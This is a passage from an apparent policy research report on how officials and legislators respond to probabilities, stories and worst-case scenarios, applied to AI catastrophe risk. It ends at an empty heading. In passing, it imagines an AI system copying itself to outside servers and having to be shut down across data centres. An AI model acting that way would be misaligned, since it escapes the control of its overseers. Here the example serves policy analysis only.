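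With two categories, roughly what a reader gets from "we judge that it will happen", the average score became 31% worse. It became 12% worse with three categories and only about 2% worse with seven equal ones. With the seven-phrase scale that US intelligence adopted in 2015, the loss was under 1%, so using a good set of words made little difference to most forecasters' scores.

Superforecasters lost far more, 40% with seven equal categories and 6% with the 2015 scale. These percentages look large partly because their errors were very small to begin with. If a forecaster gives 3% to an event that does not happen, the squared error is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, raises the error more than fivefold, but only to about 0.005.

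Rounding matters more for estimates of human extinction from AI, since most of them are near zero. The superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the AI experts' median of 3% and the experts' 75th percentile of 12% would all become "remote", or about 7%. A government might reasonably treat 0.38% and 12% very differently, but the tournament does not show that anybody can tell such chances apart decades ahead. The average forecast was for 76 days ahead, and rounding the estimates nearest to 0% and 100% slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole.

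### Officials who receive numbers

Critics of numbers in intelligence reports have long worried that a percentage looks more scientific than it is and so might encourage officials to act rashly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials, 208 at the US National War College and 199 at Air University. About 62% were serving American officers, typically lieutenant colonels and colonels. The others were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The researchers gave the same tests to members of the public.

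Officials at the War College read three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers varied whether the odds looked good, middling or poor, and randomly chose whether each official saw them in words or percentages. In the middling version of the rescue, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a particular compound and that, if they were, special forces could "very likely" bring them out alive. The other group read 65% and 80%. Both groups also read about the risks to soldiers and civilians. Officials then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information.

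Air University officials saw only this version of the rescue, and reading percentages instead of words made them more cautious. Support for the raid averaged 5.33 among those who read words and 4.52 among those who read percentages. Support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Each gap is about half a standard deviation, a common measure of how much answers vary.

The War College results were weaker. Support for the middling rescue fell by 0.92 points with numbers, but the average fall across all the cases and versions was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, the average fall was 0.45, and the middling versions again showed the largest effect. Numbers did not reliably increase support for acting in any version, so these results don't support the fear that percentages make officials rash. The evidence that percentages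 make officials more cautious comes mostly from a single rescue mission.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. Part of the reason may be that officials can multiply numerical probabilities. An official who reads 65% and 80% can calculate that the raid has only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, which is not possible with "likely" and "very likely".

The words may also have conveyed better odds than the numbers did. The researchers translated "unlikely", their term for the risk of harming civilians, as 35%, but a review they cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16% and "likely" to mean 69%. Officials who read the words may therefore have pictured a safer raid with a better chance of success. If so, they were sensibly responding to different odds, and the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of numbers as such. However, the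 officials saw all seven terms laid out in order, which may have narrowed the gap between the words and the numbers.

### Officials who make their own estimates

The War College officials were less accurate when they had to express their own estimates as numbers. In a second experiment, they judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half used percentages and half used seven phrases, and the researchers converted both to a common scale before scoring them. The percentage group's Brier scores were 14% worse. With other methods of conversion and scoring, the gap was between 6% and 17%.

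Officials were less accurate when they used percentages because they were too certain. Estimates in percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for estimates in words, and this difference accounted for the whole gap in accuracy. The problem was concentrated among the least accurate officials, and using numbers did not reliably reduce accuracy in the more accurate half. An adviser's percentage may therefore be too extreme even if it makes a minister more careful.

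Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied overconfidence on a much larger scale. A total of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates between 2015 and 2023 at military colleges in Canada, Norway, Italy and the United States. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman checked how well calibrated the answers were.

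Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they considered likelier were true more often, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

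These were quick answers to a survey, and a different set of questions could have produced a larger or smaller error. Careful analysis can instead show too little certainty, as an earlier study cited by Friedman found in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The 57% figure is therefore better evidence of the impression an official might form during a briefing than of an intelligence agency's considered work.

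Another experiment in the study tested whether officials give a higher probability to whichever possibility they are asked about. For example, some estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 questions with reversed versions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Tversky and Koehler's support theory does not predict this, because its formula makes the probabilities of two rival hypotheses add up to exactly 100%. An official asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe may likewise give too high a figure, and an adviser could check by asking other officials for the chance that it does not.

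Friedman also had some officials answer in words, and they too were overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. He concludes that the choice between words and numbers made little difference, but the results for low probabilities are less clear. Statements that officials called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, which is within the range the phrase was meant to cover. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Perhaps officials used "remote chance" only when they were especially sure a statement was false. The comparison is rough, because the numerical results include surveys in which nobody answered in words.

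### Two minutes of training

Officials made better estimates after about two minutes of instruction. Friedman randomly chose 689 of them to read a short explanation before the survey. They learned that earlier participants had been far too certain, saw a graph of the errors, and read that almost everyone would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from making less extreme estimates.

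Even the trained officials did worse on average than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They took the survey only once, immediately after reading the explanation, so the study cannot show whether the lesson lasted. According to Friedman and colleagues, an hour of training in Tetlock's tournament had a more durable effect. That training covered topics besides overconfidence, including base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past).

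### A probability and confidence in it

Probability is the estimated chance that a claim is true, and confidence is how sound a basis the analyst has for that estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* uses the example of an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election. The analyst may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it.

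Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three questions: how much reliable evidence supports it, how far reasonable analysts disagree about it, and how much it might change if analysts kept investigating.

Two presidential decisions show why the answers matter. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme. Hayden had almost no doubt, but he gave the judgment "low confidence" because analysts could not find the rest of the programme. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so the United States had time to keep watching, and Bush decided not to strike. In 2011 the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Intelligence officials had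 run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave at any time. President Barack Obama ordered the raid, even though his advisers were less certain than Hayden had been.

To test whether officials generally make these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 of them at the National War College in 2016. Each considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The briefing also varied in how much reliable evidence the analysts had, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment.

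A higher probability, less disagreement among analysts and a smaller prospect of learning more all increased officials' support for acting. More reliable evidence seemed to do so too, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. When analysts expected to learn little more, officials' support for waiting averaged 4.31 out of 7 if the analysts agreed and 5.01 if they disagreed. When further investigation could change the assessment, support for waiting averaged above 5 either way.

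### Applying the results to AI risk

These experiments compare words with numbers, not scenarios with bare probabilities. The officials who saw percentages also read about the hostages, the compound and the soldiers who might die. The results suggest how to write the odds in a scenario, but not how an official would respond to a 10% chance of extinction with no explanation of how it could happen. The odds in the rescue cases were also mostly between 35% and 80%, and an official who handles those sensibly may still struggle with 0.4% or 3%.

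The caution that numbers produced might not lead to support for AI regulation either. In the 2017 cases, acting meant sending soldiers into danger, launching a strike or getting involved in a foreign conflict, so caution meant holding back. With AI, a government might act to prevent harm, and waiting could be the riskier choice. The closest case in these studies is the proposal to restrict air travel, a costly precaution against a threat that might not be real. It received the least support in Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey, an average of 2.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the rescue and 4.2 for the drone strike. The cases differed in many other ways, but the result gives little reason to expect officials to support a measure just because it is a precaution.

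Dividing confidence into three questions may be the most useful part of this research for AI. An adviser could give a minister the AI experts' median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100, and explain how widely the experts disagreed and that no track record supports any of their figures. The adviser could also say which figures might change within a year, for example after new tests of what AI systems can do. If ministers respond as the War College officials did, many will want to wait after hearing this. Whether waiting is wise depends on what they could learn and what might happen in the meantime, so the adviser would need to explain both.

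Calibration training needs similar care. Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than 10%. That advice would have helped officials in his survey, because many of the statements they doubted were true. But applying it to a 3% chance of extinction would make a disputed estimate look like an emergency. Training on base rates would avoid this mistake for most rare events, but extinction caused by AI has no past frequency to start from.

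## Stories and data in trials with elected officials

The officers and civil servants in Friedman's studies did not have to win elections. Other randomised trials, mostly in the United States, have tested whether a story about a person or family persuades legislators and local officials better than research findings do. Nearly all concern health or family policy. Their stories describe problems that already exist, and their data are counts, costs and study results, whereas a 3% chance of extinction is a statement of belief. Even so, these trials are the most direct evidence on how elected officials respond to a concrete account, and stories did not do especially well in them.

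### Legislators and their aides

In 2009 a team led by the public health researcher Ross Brownson gave each of 291 state policymakers one of four briefs on how mammograms can reduce deaths from breast cancer. Two briefs centred on a story and two on data, and each type had one version with state figures and one with more local figures. The participants worked in six states and included legislators, legislative staff and executive branch administrators.

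All three groups found the briefs clear and credible, and overall the format barely affected whether people expected to use them. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a review of such studies, reports averages between 3.3 and 3.4 on a five-point scale. But legislators found the data brief with state figures most useful, while their staff preferred the story brief with state figures.

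Each version reached an average of only about 24 people per group, and Brownson's team compared four outcomes, so this split could be due to chance. If it is real, an aide might pass on a memorable story to a legislator who would have preferred the figures.

### A childcare story that did not persuade legislators

A larger trial, reported in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021), tested whether a story could change legislators' views on policy. The researchers invited all 7,387 US state and territorial legislators with a valid email address to take an online survey. They sent eight reminders and made three rounds of phone calls between August and November 2019. After excluding incomplete responses and people who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, they analysed 623 legislators, about 8% of those invited.

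The researchers randomly divided the legislators into four groups. One group read a 521-word argument for state spending on childcare. Another read a 671-word story that made the same case through Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children until their city began to subsidise it. A third group read the argument and a shortened version of the story, and the fourth read nothing.

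The story also contained data. *Storytelling for Social Change* (Winett and Niederdeppe, 2022) reprints it, including its statements that infant care costs more than public college tuition in most states and that each dollar spent on early learning returns over eight dollars to the community. The trial therefore compared an argument with and without characters, rather than a pure story with pure statistics.

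Afterwards, legislators rated their support for three policies: subsidies for families, incentives to open good childcare centres, and incentives to train childcare workers and pay them a living wage. They also rated how likely they were to discuss each policy with other legislators, introduce it for debate or ask an aide for a brief on it. Finally, they rated statements for and against state investment in childcare. The table shows how the story group's average answers differed from those of two other groups. The percentages in brackets show how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

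| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Story compared with no message | Story compared with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 (21%) | −0.31 (17%) |
| Intention to act on them | −0.36 (4%) | −0.24 (21%) |
| Agreement with statements in favour | −0.30 (6%) | −0.37 (3%) |
| Agreement with statements against | +0.42 (2%) | +0.49 (1%) |

At the usual 5% threshold, the story had no detectable effect on legislators' support, but it made them less inclined to act than if they had read nothing. The argument did not raise support either, and adding the shortened story to it did not improve any of the four outcomes. The results are compatible with the story changing support by anything from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 0.15, so it might have lowered support moderately and probably did not raise it much.

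Republicans supported the policies almost three points less than Democrats did, a far larger gap than any message produced. The story's effects on support and intention to act did not differ significantly by party, or by whether legislators called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative on social or fiscal questions. Its effect differed significantly by party only for agreement with the favourable statements, which it reduced by 0.57 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap between fiscal conservatives and fiscal liberals was similar, but the overall test for differences by fiscal ideology narrowly missed significance.

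Later accounts make the partisan pattern sound stronger. Writing for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which funded the work, the researchers said the story appeared to deepen political divides. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) cites the trial as evidence that stories lowered Republicans' support for the policies and raised Democrats'. The original paper's results section does not establish either change.

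Even the fall in intention to act could partly reflect who happened to be in the story group. The main analysis, as the paper describes it, did not adjust for how much each legislator had supported the policies beforehand. Republicans' intention to act was 1.7 points lower than Democrats', so a group with ten percentage points more Republicans would have scored about 0.17 points lower whatever its members had read, or nearly half the reported effect. The groups did not differ significantly by party, but a test of this size could easily miss a gap of a few percentage points. The 20-second rule could also have made the groups less alike, because it removed people only from the groups that had something to read.

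### Why the same story worked on the public

The story did help in a parallel trial with the public, also led by the communication researcher Jeff Niederdeppe. *Evidence-Based Message Strategies to Increase Public Support for State Investment* (2021) reports that 4,363 members of an online panel took part in August and September 2019. Those who read the story supported state investment in childcare more than those who read nothing. Among people who had initially opposed this investment, the story also produced more support than the plain argument.

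This gain was gone two weeks later, after 1,436 of the participants read a message against the policies. Because everyone read the opposing message, the trial cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the counterargument. Winett and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 14 other studies in which the effects of stories were about as large after two weeks as at first. The counterargument may therefore have reduced the gain more than time did, and legislators hear counterarguments constantly.

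Winett and colleagues suggested several reasons why legislators responded differently from the public, but they could test few of them. One is that most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may have been thinking of their own voting records rather than of Alisha and Jason. To test whether such experience mattered, the researchers compared members of health or education committees with other legislators and found no sign that they reacted differently. This is only a partial test, because a legislator can have a long record on childcare without sitting on either committee.

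Partisanship is another possible reason. In *Narrative approach can change minds on child care spending* (Fleischman, 2021), Niederdeppe says he was not surprised that the story worked on the public, partly because ordinary people do not generally treat childcare as a partisan issue. Legislators clearly did, but if partisanship had turned them against the story, its effects should have differed more consistently by party. The researchers also did not measure how polarised each legislature was.

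Fiscally liberal legislators began with an average support of 6.36 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. That could explain why their support did not rise, but not why any outcome got worse. Fiscal conservatives began near 3 and had plenty of room to become more supportive.

The explanations based on a legislator's job are untested. A legislator needs to know what a subsidy would cost, what it would displace in the budget and whether constituents want it, and the story included little of this information. Legislators also tell stories to win votes for their own bills, so they may be quicker than most readers to notice when someone is trying to persuade them with one.

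The story may have been badly suited to conservatives, because it emphasised that every family should get what it needs regardless of income. It also stressed parents returning to work, although earlier researchers had warned that this makes people think of childcare as a place to store children. Neither fault explains much by itself, since the same text worked on the public across party lines.

The difference between the two trials may also be smaller than it looks. The legislator sample was one-seventh the size of the public sample, and the researchers compared the results without testing the difference statistically. Winett and Niederdeppe acknowledge that they cannot know why the outcomes differed.

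A single detail can make a story backfire. In an earlier study, Niederdeppe used a story about a boy with obesity to draw attention to social causes. The story mentioned in passing that his favourite video game was the violent shooter "Doom". Every audience took this as proof of bad parenting and blamed the parents for his weight. An AI scenario that names a real company or country could backfire in the same way if officials read it as an accusation and miss the point about risk.

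### Local officials and local data

Local officials also did not find a story a convincing reason to act. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, tested four briefs on how zoning rules could help reduce obesity. The "usual" brief gave research findings in plain language. The "risk" brief used comparisons and graphics to make the data easier to grasp. The "story" brief followed characters who lived in differently zoned areas, and the "mixed" brief combined the story with the risk data. Mayors, council members and county officials each read one brief and rated it.

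| Share of officials who agreed | Usual | Risk | Story | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was believable | 80.5% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| It affected them emotionally | 25.6% | 28.4% | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| It gave a strong reason to change the rules | 58.5% | 51.9% | 31.7% | 42.2% |
| They were likely to use it | 42.7% | 46.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% |

Only the differences in the "strong reason" row were larger than chance would easily produce. Officials who read the story were the least likely to think they had been given a strong reason to act, even though more of them reported an emotional effect. They may have been right, because the story offered less evidence if its characters took up space that the usual brief gave to research.

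The sample was small and unusual. Dodson and colleagues invited 7,950 officials, and 331 (about 4%) finished the survey. Nearly half of them were 67 or older. Officials who answer a survey about research may value research more than their colleagues do, so a story might be less likely to persuade them.

Dodson and colleagues' best-known advice is to include local data. Before reading a brief, 92% of officials said that data on local impact were important or very important in deciding what to work on. Their odds of saying they would use the brief were about seven times those of the other officials. For example, if 10% of the other officials said they would use it, about 45% of this group would say the same. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 53 times, because only about 25 officials did not consider local data important.

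More importantly, this result concerns what officials said they cared about before they read anything. Dodson and colleagues did not compare briefs with and without local data, so the trial does not show that local data make a brief more persuasive. People who say they value data may be more willing to say they will use a brief.

To test the effect of local data, Purtle and colleagues emailed more than 6,000 state legislators in March and April 2021 about child abuse and other harmful childhood experiences, with a link to a one-page brief. They randomly assigned whole states to one of three versions so that legislators in the same state would not compare different emails. One version gave national figures, another gave figures for the legislator's own state, and the third added the cost to that state's public services.

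State figures alone did not raise the open rate. Recipients opened the first email 18.5% of the time when it had national figures, 14.9% when it had state figures, and 22.8% when it had both state figures and state costs. The version with costs had a similar advantage in the second email. The extra openings must have come from its subject line, which mentioned economic impact, because recipients saw that before anything else. Only 2% to 3% of recipients clicked through to the brief, and that rate did not differ significantly between versions.

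The advantage of the version with costs came entirely from Democrats. In the first email, 28.4% of them opened that version and 19.3% opened the version with national figures. Among Republicans, the shares were 17.4% and 17.8%. In a 2017 survey, however, Republicans had rated economic evidence as more important than Democrats had, so what legislators say they want is a poor guide to what they will open.

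These results are also less certain than the number of emails suggests, because legislators in the same state tend to behave alike and Purtle and colleagues had only 50 states to assign. When they allowed for this, they could no longer rule out chance as the reason for the higher opening rate. They also could not tell whether a legislator or an aide had opened an email.

### Emails about AI and briefings on real bills

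*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a trial that used the same method for AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. Some emails told a story, either about competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a third type gave only the think tank's background. The researchers then tracked who clicked on a link or registered for a webinar.

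*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the paper on the trial, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the background email. The two increases are too close to show that either approach is better. Both are relative, so if 3% of legislators had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring the share to about 4%. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that outreach works better while a subject is new.

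The trial measured only attention, and aides might have made some of the clicks. But the researchers could observe nearly every legislator's office without a survey, so they avoided the low response rates of the childcare and zoning trials.

*Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* tested whether including personal stories in an email invitation would bring more policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a briefing. Those who received a story were less likely to attend than those who did not. Severe floods during the trial may explain part of the gap, because many elected officials had evacuations to manage.

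Evidence on official action comes mainly from briefings on bills. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* cites an experiment in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing were 60% more likely to support the bill it covered. However, Zelizer, in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, found that briefings in a state legislature persuaded only members already inclined to support a bill, so they increased polarisation as well as support.

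### From present problems to future catastrophes

None of these trials gave elected officials a scenario about a future catastrophe. Even the AI emails described an arrest that had already happened and a rivalry already under way. Researchers have tested warnings about AI catastrophe mostly on the public.

This difference could make scenarios less persuasive. A legislator can compare Alisha and Jason with families in the district and ask an aide what childcare costs there. The legislator has no similar way to check a story about an AI system that copies itself to outside servers in 2029, and so has to rely more on the writer's judgment. In the childcare story, the city's subsidy also solved the couple's problem, whereas a scenario that ends in disaster may leave a legislator unsure which law would have prevented it.

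However, few legislators have a voting record on losing control of AI. If the childcare story failed because legislators had already taken sides, an AI scenario might meet less resistance. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan. An AI scenario would lose this advantage as the parties developed opposing positions, so a 2021 trial of AI messages may already be a poor guide to how legislators would respond now.

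The advice to use local data is hard to apply to extinction, which has no local rate. An adviser could instead tell a state senator how many of the state's hospitals depend on a particular AI system. This would make the subject more relevant to the senator's work, but it is evidence about how much damage a failure could do in that state, not how likely AI is to kill everyone, so it would be a mistake for the senator to become more worried about extinction because of it.

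The trials also did not ask officials to estimate a probability, so they cannot show whether a story inflates elected officials' estimates, as the story about an invasion of Poland seems to have inflated the forecasters'. Support for childcare subsidies depends largely on values, and no later event will prove a legislator right or wrong. To test an AI scenario on legislators, researchers would need to ask for both a probability and a policy view, then ask again after the legislators had heard the opposing case.

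## Pandemic exercises and worst-case scenarios in government planning

The trials with legislators measured opinions or clicks soon after people read a message. Governments also write scenarios for their own planning, and outsiders can sometimes check years later what happened to the plans. Two such cases are an American smallpox exercise in 2001 and the influenza scenario on which Britain based its pandemic planning before Covid-19. Neither case had a control group, so other events could explain much of what officials did next.

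### Dark Winter and its assumptions

Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise, a staged discussion in which participants decide how to respond to a crisis as organisers reveal it. It was held on June 22 and 23, 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, former senior officials played members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, in three meetings covering 14 days of an imagined smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

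The organisers made the attack vivid. Their script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), lists the briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips that players received. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine, tension rose when a newscaster on screen reported a mystery sickness in Oklahoma City. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine, the same as the country's real supply, for 280 million Americans. Keating wanted all 3.5 million Oklahomans vaccinated within 72 hours, which would have used more than a quarter of the doses. When the players asked what would happen after the game ended, Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, projected 3 million infections and 1 million deaths.

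Those totals depended heavily on the assumed transmission rate. A critical Fox News commentary, *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, points out that the designers assumed each patient would infect at least ten people, who would each infect ten more, and so on. The designers called this conservative, but epidemiologists who modelled smallpox afterwards used much lower figures. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) assumed three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treated two to five as plausible for historic smallpox.

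The gap grows with every round of infection. If nobody intervenes, an outbreak that starts with 100 people produces 2,700 new cases in the third round if each patient infects three others, and 100,000 if each infects ten. At the lower rate, responses other than mass vaccination also look more workable. In Meltzer and colleagues' model, quarantine alone could stop the outbreak if officials isolated at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day. *Surveillance and Control Measures during Smallpox Outbreaks* (Kerrod, Geddes and colleagues, 2005) reviewed past outbreaks and found that targeted surveillance and containment had worked.

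The designers had some reason to choose a high number. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so nobody under 30 had any protection. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* notes that much of the early spread happens before doctors recognise an outbreak, and in Yugoslavia in 1972 a single patient infected 38 others. Ten is therefore defensible for an unlucky first round, but much harder to defend for later rounds, when people know about the disease and avoid the sick.

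The players were poorly placed to object to the script's assumptions. Even those who had taken part in many Defense Department exercises knew little about epidemics, and they were given only one set of assumptions. Comparing several models would have shown them how much depended on which assumptions were chosen. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* reports that smallpox models with different assumptions had widely different policy implications.

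### What Dark Winter changed

O'Toole told Pitt Med that the exercise was meant to shock influential people in Washington and had "succeeded magnificently". A month after the exercise, Nunn testified to Congress that a biological attack "fits no existing category of security threats". But relatively few people heard about Dark Winter that summer, and most of those who did were not very alarmed. This is the best available evidence of what the exercise achieved by itself. It won the attention of people who attended, and at least one of them took the warning to Congress.

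After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. According to Pitt Med, the government ordered new vaccine within the week, and the country later held 300 million doses.

That account comes from the magazine of a university that O'Toole and her colleagues had recently joined. The order of events does not show that the briefing caused the purchase. The government had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, and in May 2001 President George W. Bush had put Cheney in charge of preparing for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The briefing also came soon after terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people, and Cheney might have bought more vaccine even without seeing the tapes.

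The anthrax letters, which killed five people that autumn, cannot explain an order placed in September, because doctors did not announce the first case until October 4. They probably explain much of what came later. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* credits them, not Dark Winter, with focusing attention on biological terrorism. The exercise may still have influenced which threat officials chose to prepare for. Officials newly afraid of terrorism could have worried about many diseases and kinds of attack, and Dark Winter had given some of them a detailed memory of facing smallpox with too little vaccine.

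The vaccination campaign that followed fell far short of its target. In December 2002 Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers who would respond to an attack. Officials hoped to reach about 500,000 in the first stage and up to 10 million emergency workers later. By the end of 2003, fewer than 40,000 civilians had volunteered, under 8% of the first target. Potential volunteers worried about side effects, including heart inflammation, and Congress did not set up compensation for injuries until April 2003. The armed forces, which could order people to take part, vaccinated about 450,000 by mid-2003.

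A few officials with a budget could buy a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, but the vaccination campaign required hundreds of thousands of nurses and doctors to accept a personal risk. Most of them had never seen Dark Winter or heard convincing evidence that an attack was likely. The government was also preparing to invade Iraq, which it feared might have smallpox, so the campaign's failure is weak evidence about the exercise's influence.

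### How Britain's risk register works

The British government takes a more systematic approach and attaches a probability to each scenario. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describe a method with five main steps:

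1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government about what could go wrong, and make one department responsible for each risk.
2. The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk after it has excluded highly unlikely extremes.
3. It estimates the chance of the scenario within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for deliberate attacks. The answer goes into one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%.
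4. It scores the harm from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences for seven things, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.
5. Panels of outside experts challenge the assessment, and the government plots the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains why each risk gets a worst case. If departments could choose their own scenarios, the government might compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another. The 2026 register gives worst cases for 95 risks. A pandemic that makes up to half the population ill has the highest impact score and a 5–25% likelihood.

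The probability of a pandemic and the death toll in the worst case are easy to mismatch. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, an official told him in a note that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. None of those three pandemics killed anywhere near 750,000 people in Britain, so the 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and one that deadly would be much rarer. A minister who took 3% as the annual chance of 750,000 deaths would have overestimated the danger of influenza. The 3% is consistent with the current band for pandemics, since it implies a chance of about 14% over five years (1 − 0.97⁵).

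AI does not have its own square on the grid. The guide classes AI's "evolving impact" as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, which the government assesses by a separate method. Departments must then say how AI could worsen acute risks, such as cyberattacks. This approach suits a gradual loss of jobs or public trust better than a sudden loss of control, which officials would have to respond to within hours or days.

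### One influenza scenario before Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found five major flaws in how Britain had assessed risk. The first was that the government relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely it was. The government had a second scenario for new infectious diseases, but based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and assumed any outbreak would stay small.

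| Risk assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new infectious disease | Other people harmed by the new disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the number of deaths in the 2019 scenario for a new disease. Planners had assumed that preparing for influenza would cover any pandemic, so they had no separate scenario for another disease that spread as widely as influenza.

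The details of both scenarios discouraged officials from planning to stop an infection. In the influenza scenario, planners left out the effects of any response because they could not predict them. The Inquiry concluded that people came to see the illness and death as inevitable, and planned to cope with a pandemic instead of preventing its spread. In the scenario for a new disease, planners assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough. So neither scenario gave anyone a reason to build a system that could test, trace and isolate people nationwide. Emma Reed, the civil servant whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

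A scenario can also make people think that somebody has dealt with the danger. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly included the claim that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Some officials had noticed these problems early. In her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Deirdre Hine warned that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that departments were inconsistent in using the risk assessment to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record".

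Choosing influenza was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Experts across the Western world had advised that it was the greatest danger of its kind, and the Inquiry accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the risk assessments, argued that no government can plan for everything. She said her staff lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities to events. The Inquiry nonetheless found that SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a large coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, and that leaving one out was a "fundamental error", though it did not expect officials to have predicted Covid-19 itself.

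The Inquiry also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood, because it is hard to estimate and because very unlikely events can do enormous damage. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, who was cabinet secretary when Covid-19 arrived, said the government was slow to act partly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was.

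This evidence weakens the case for using a disputed probability to decide whether to prepare for an AI catastrophe at all. But planners still have to consider probability, because they could invent an endless number of disasters. They could choose plausible scenarios that require different responses. One AI scenario might require officials to shut down a system spread across many data centres, another to treat victims of a pathogen that a terrorist designed with AI, and a third to restore bank payments.

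### What the government has changed

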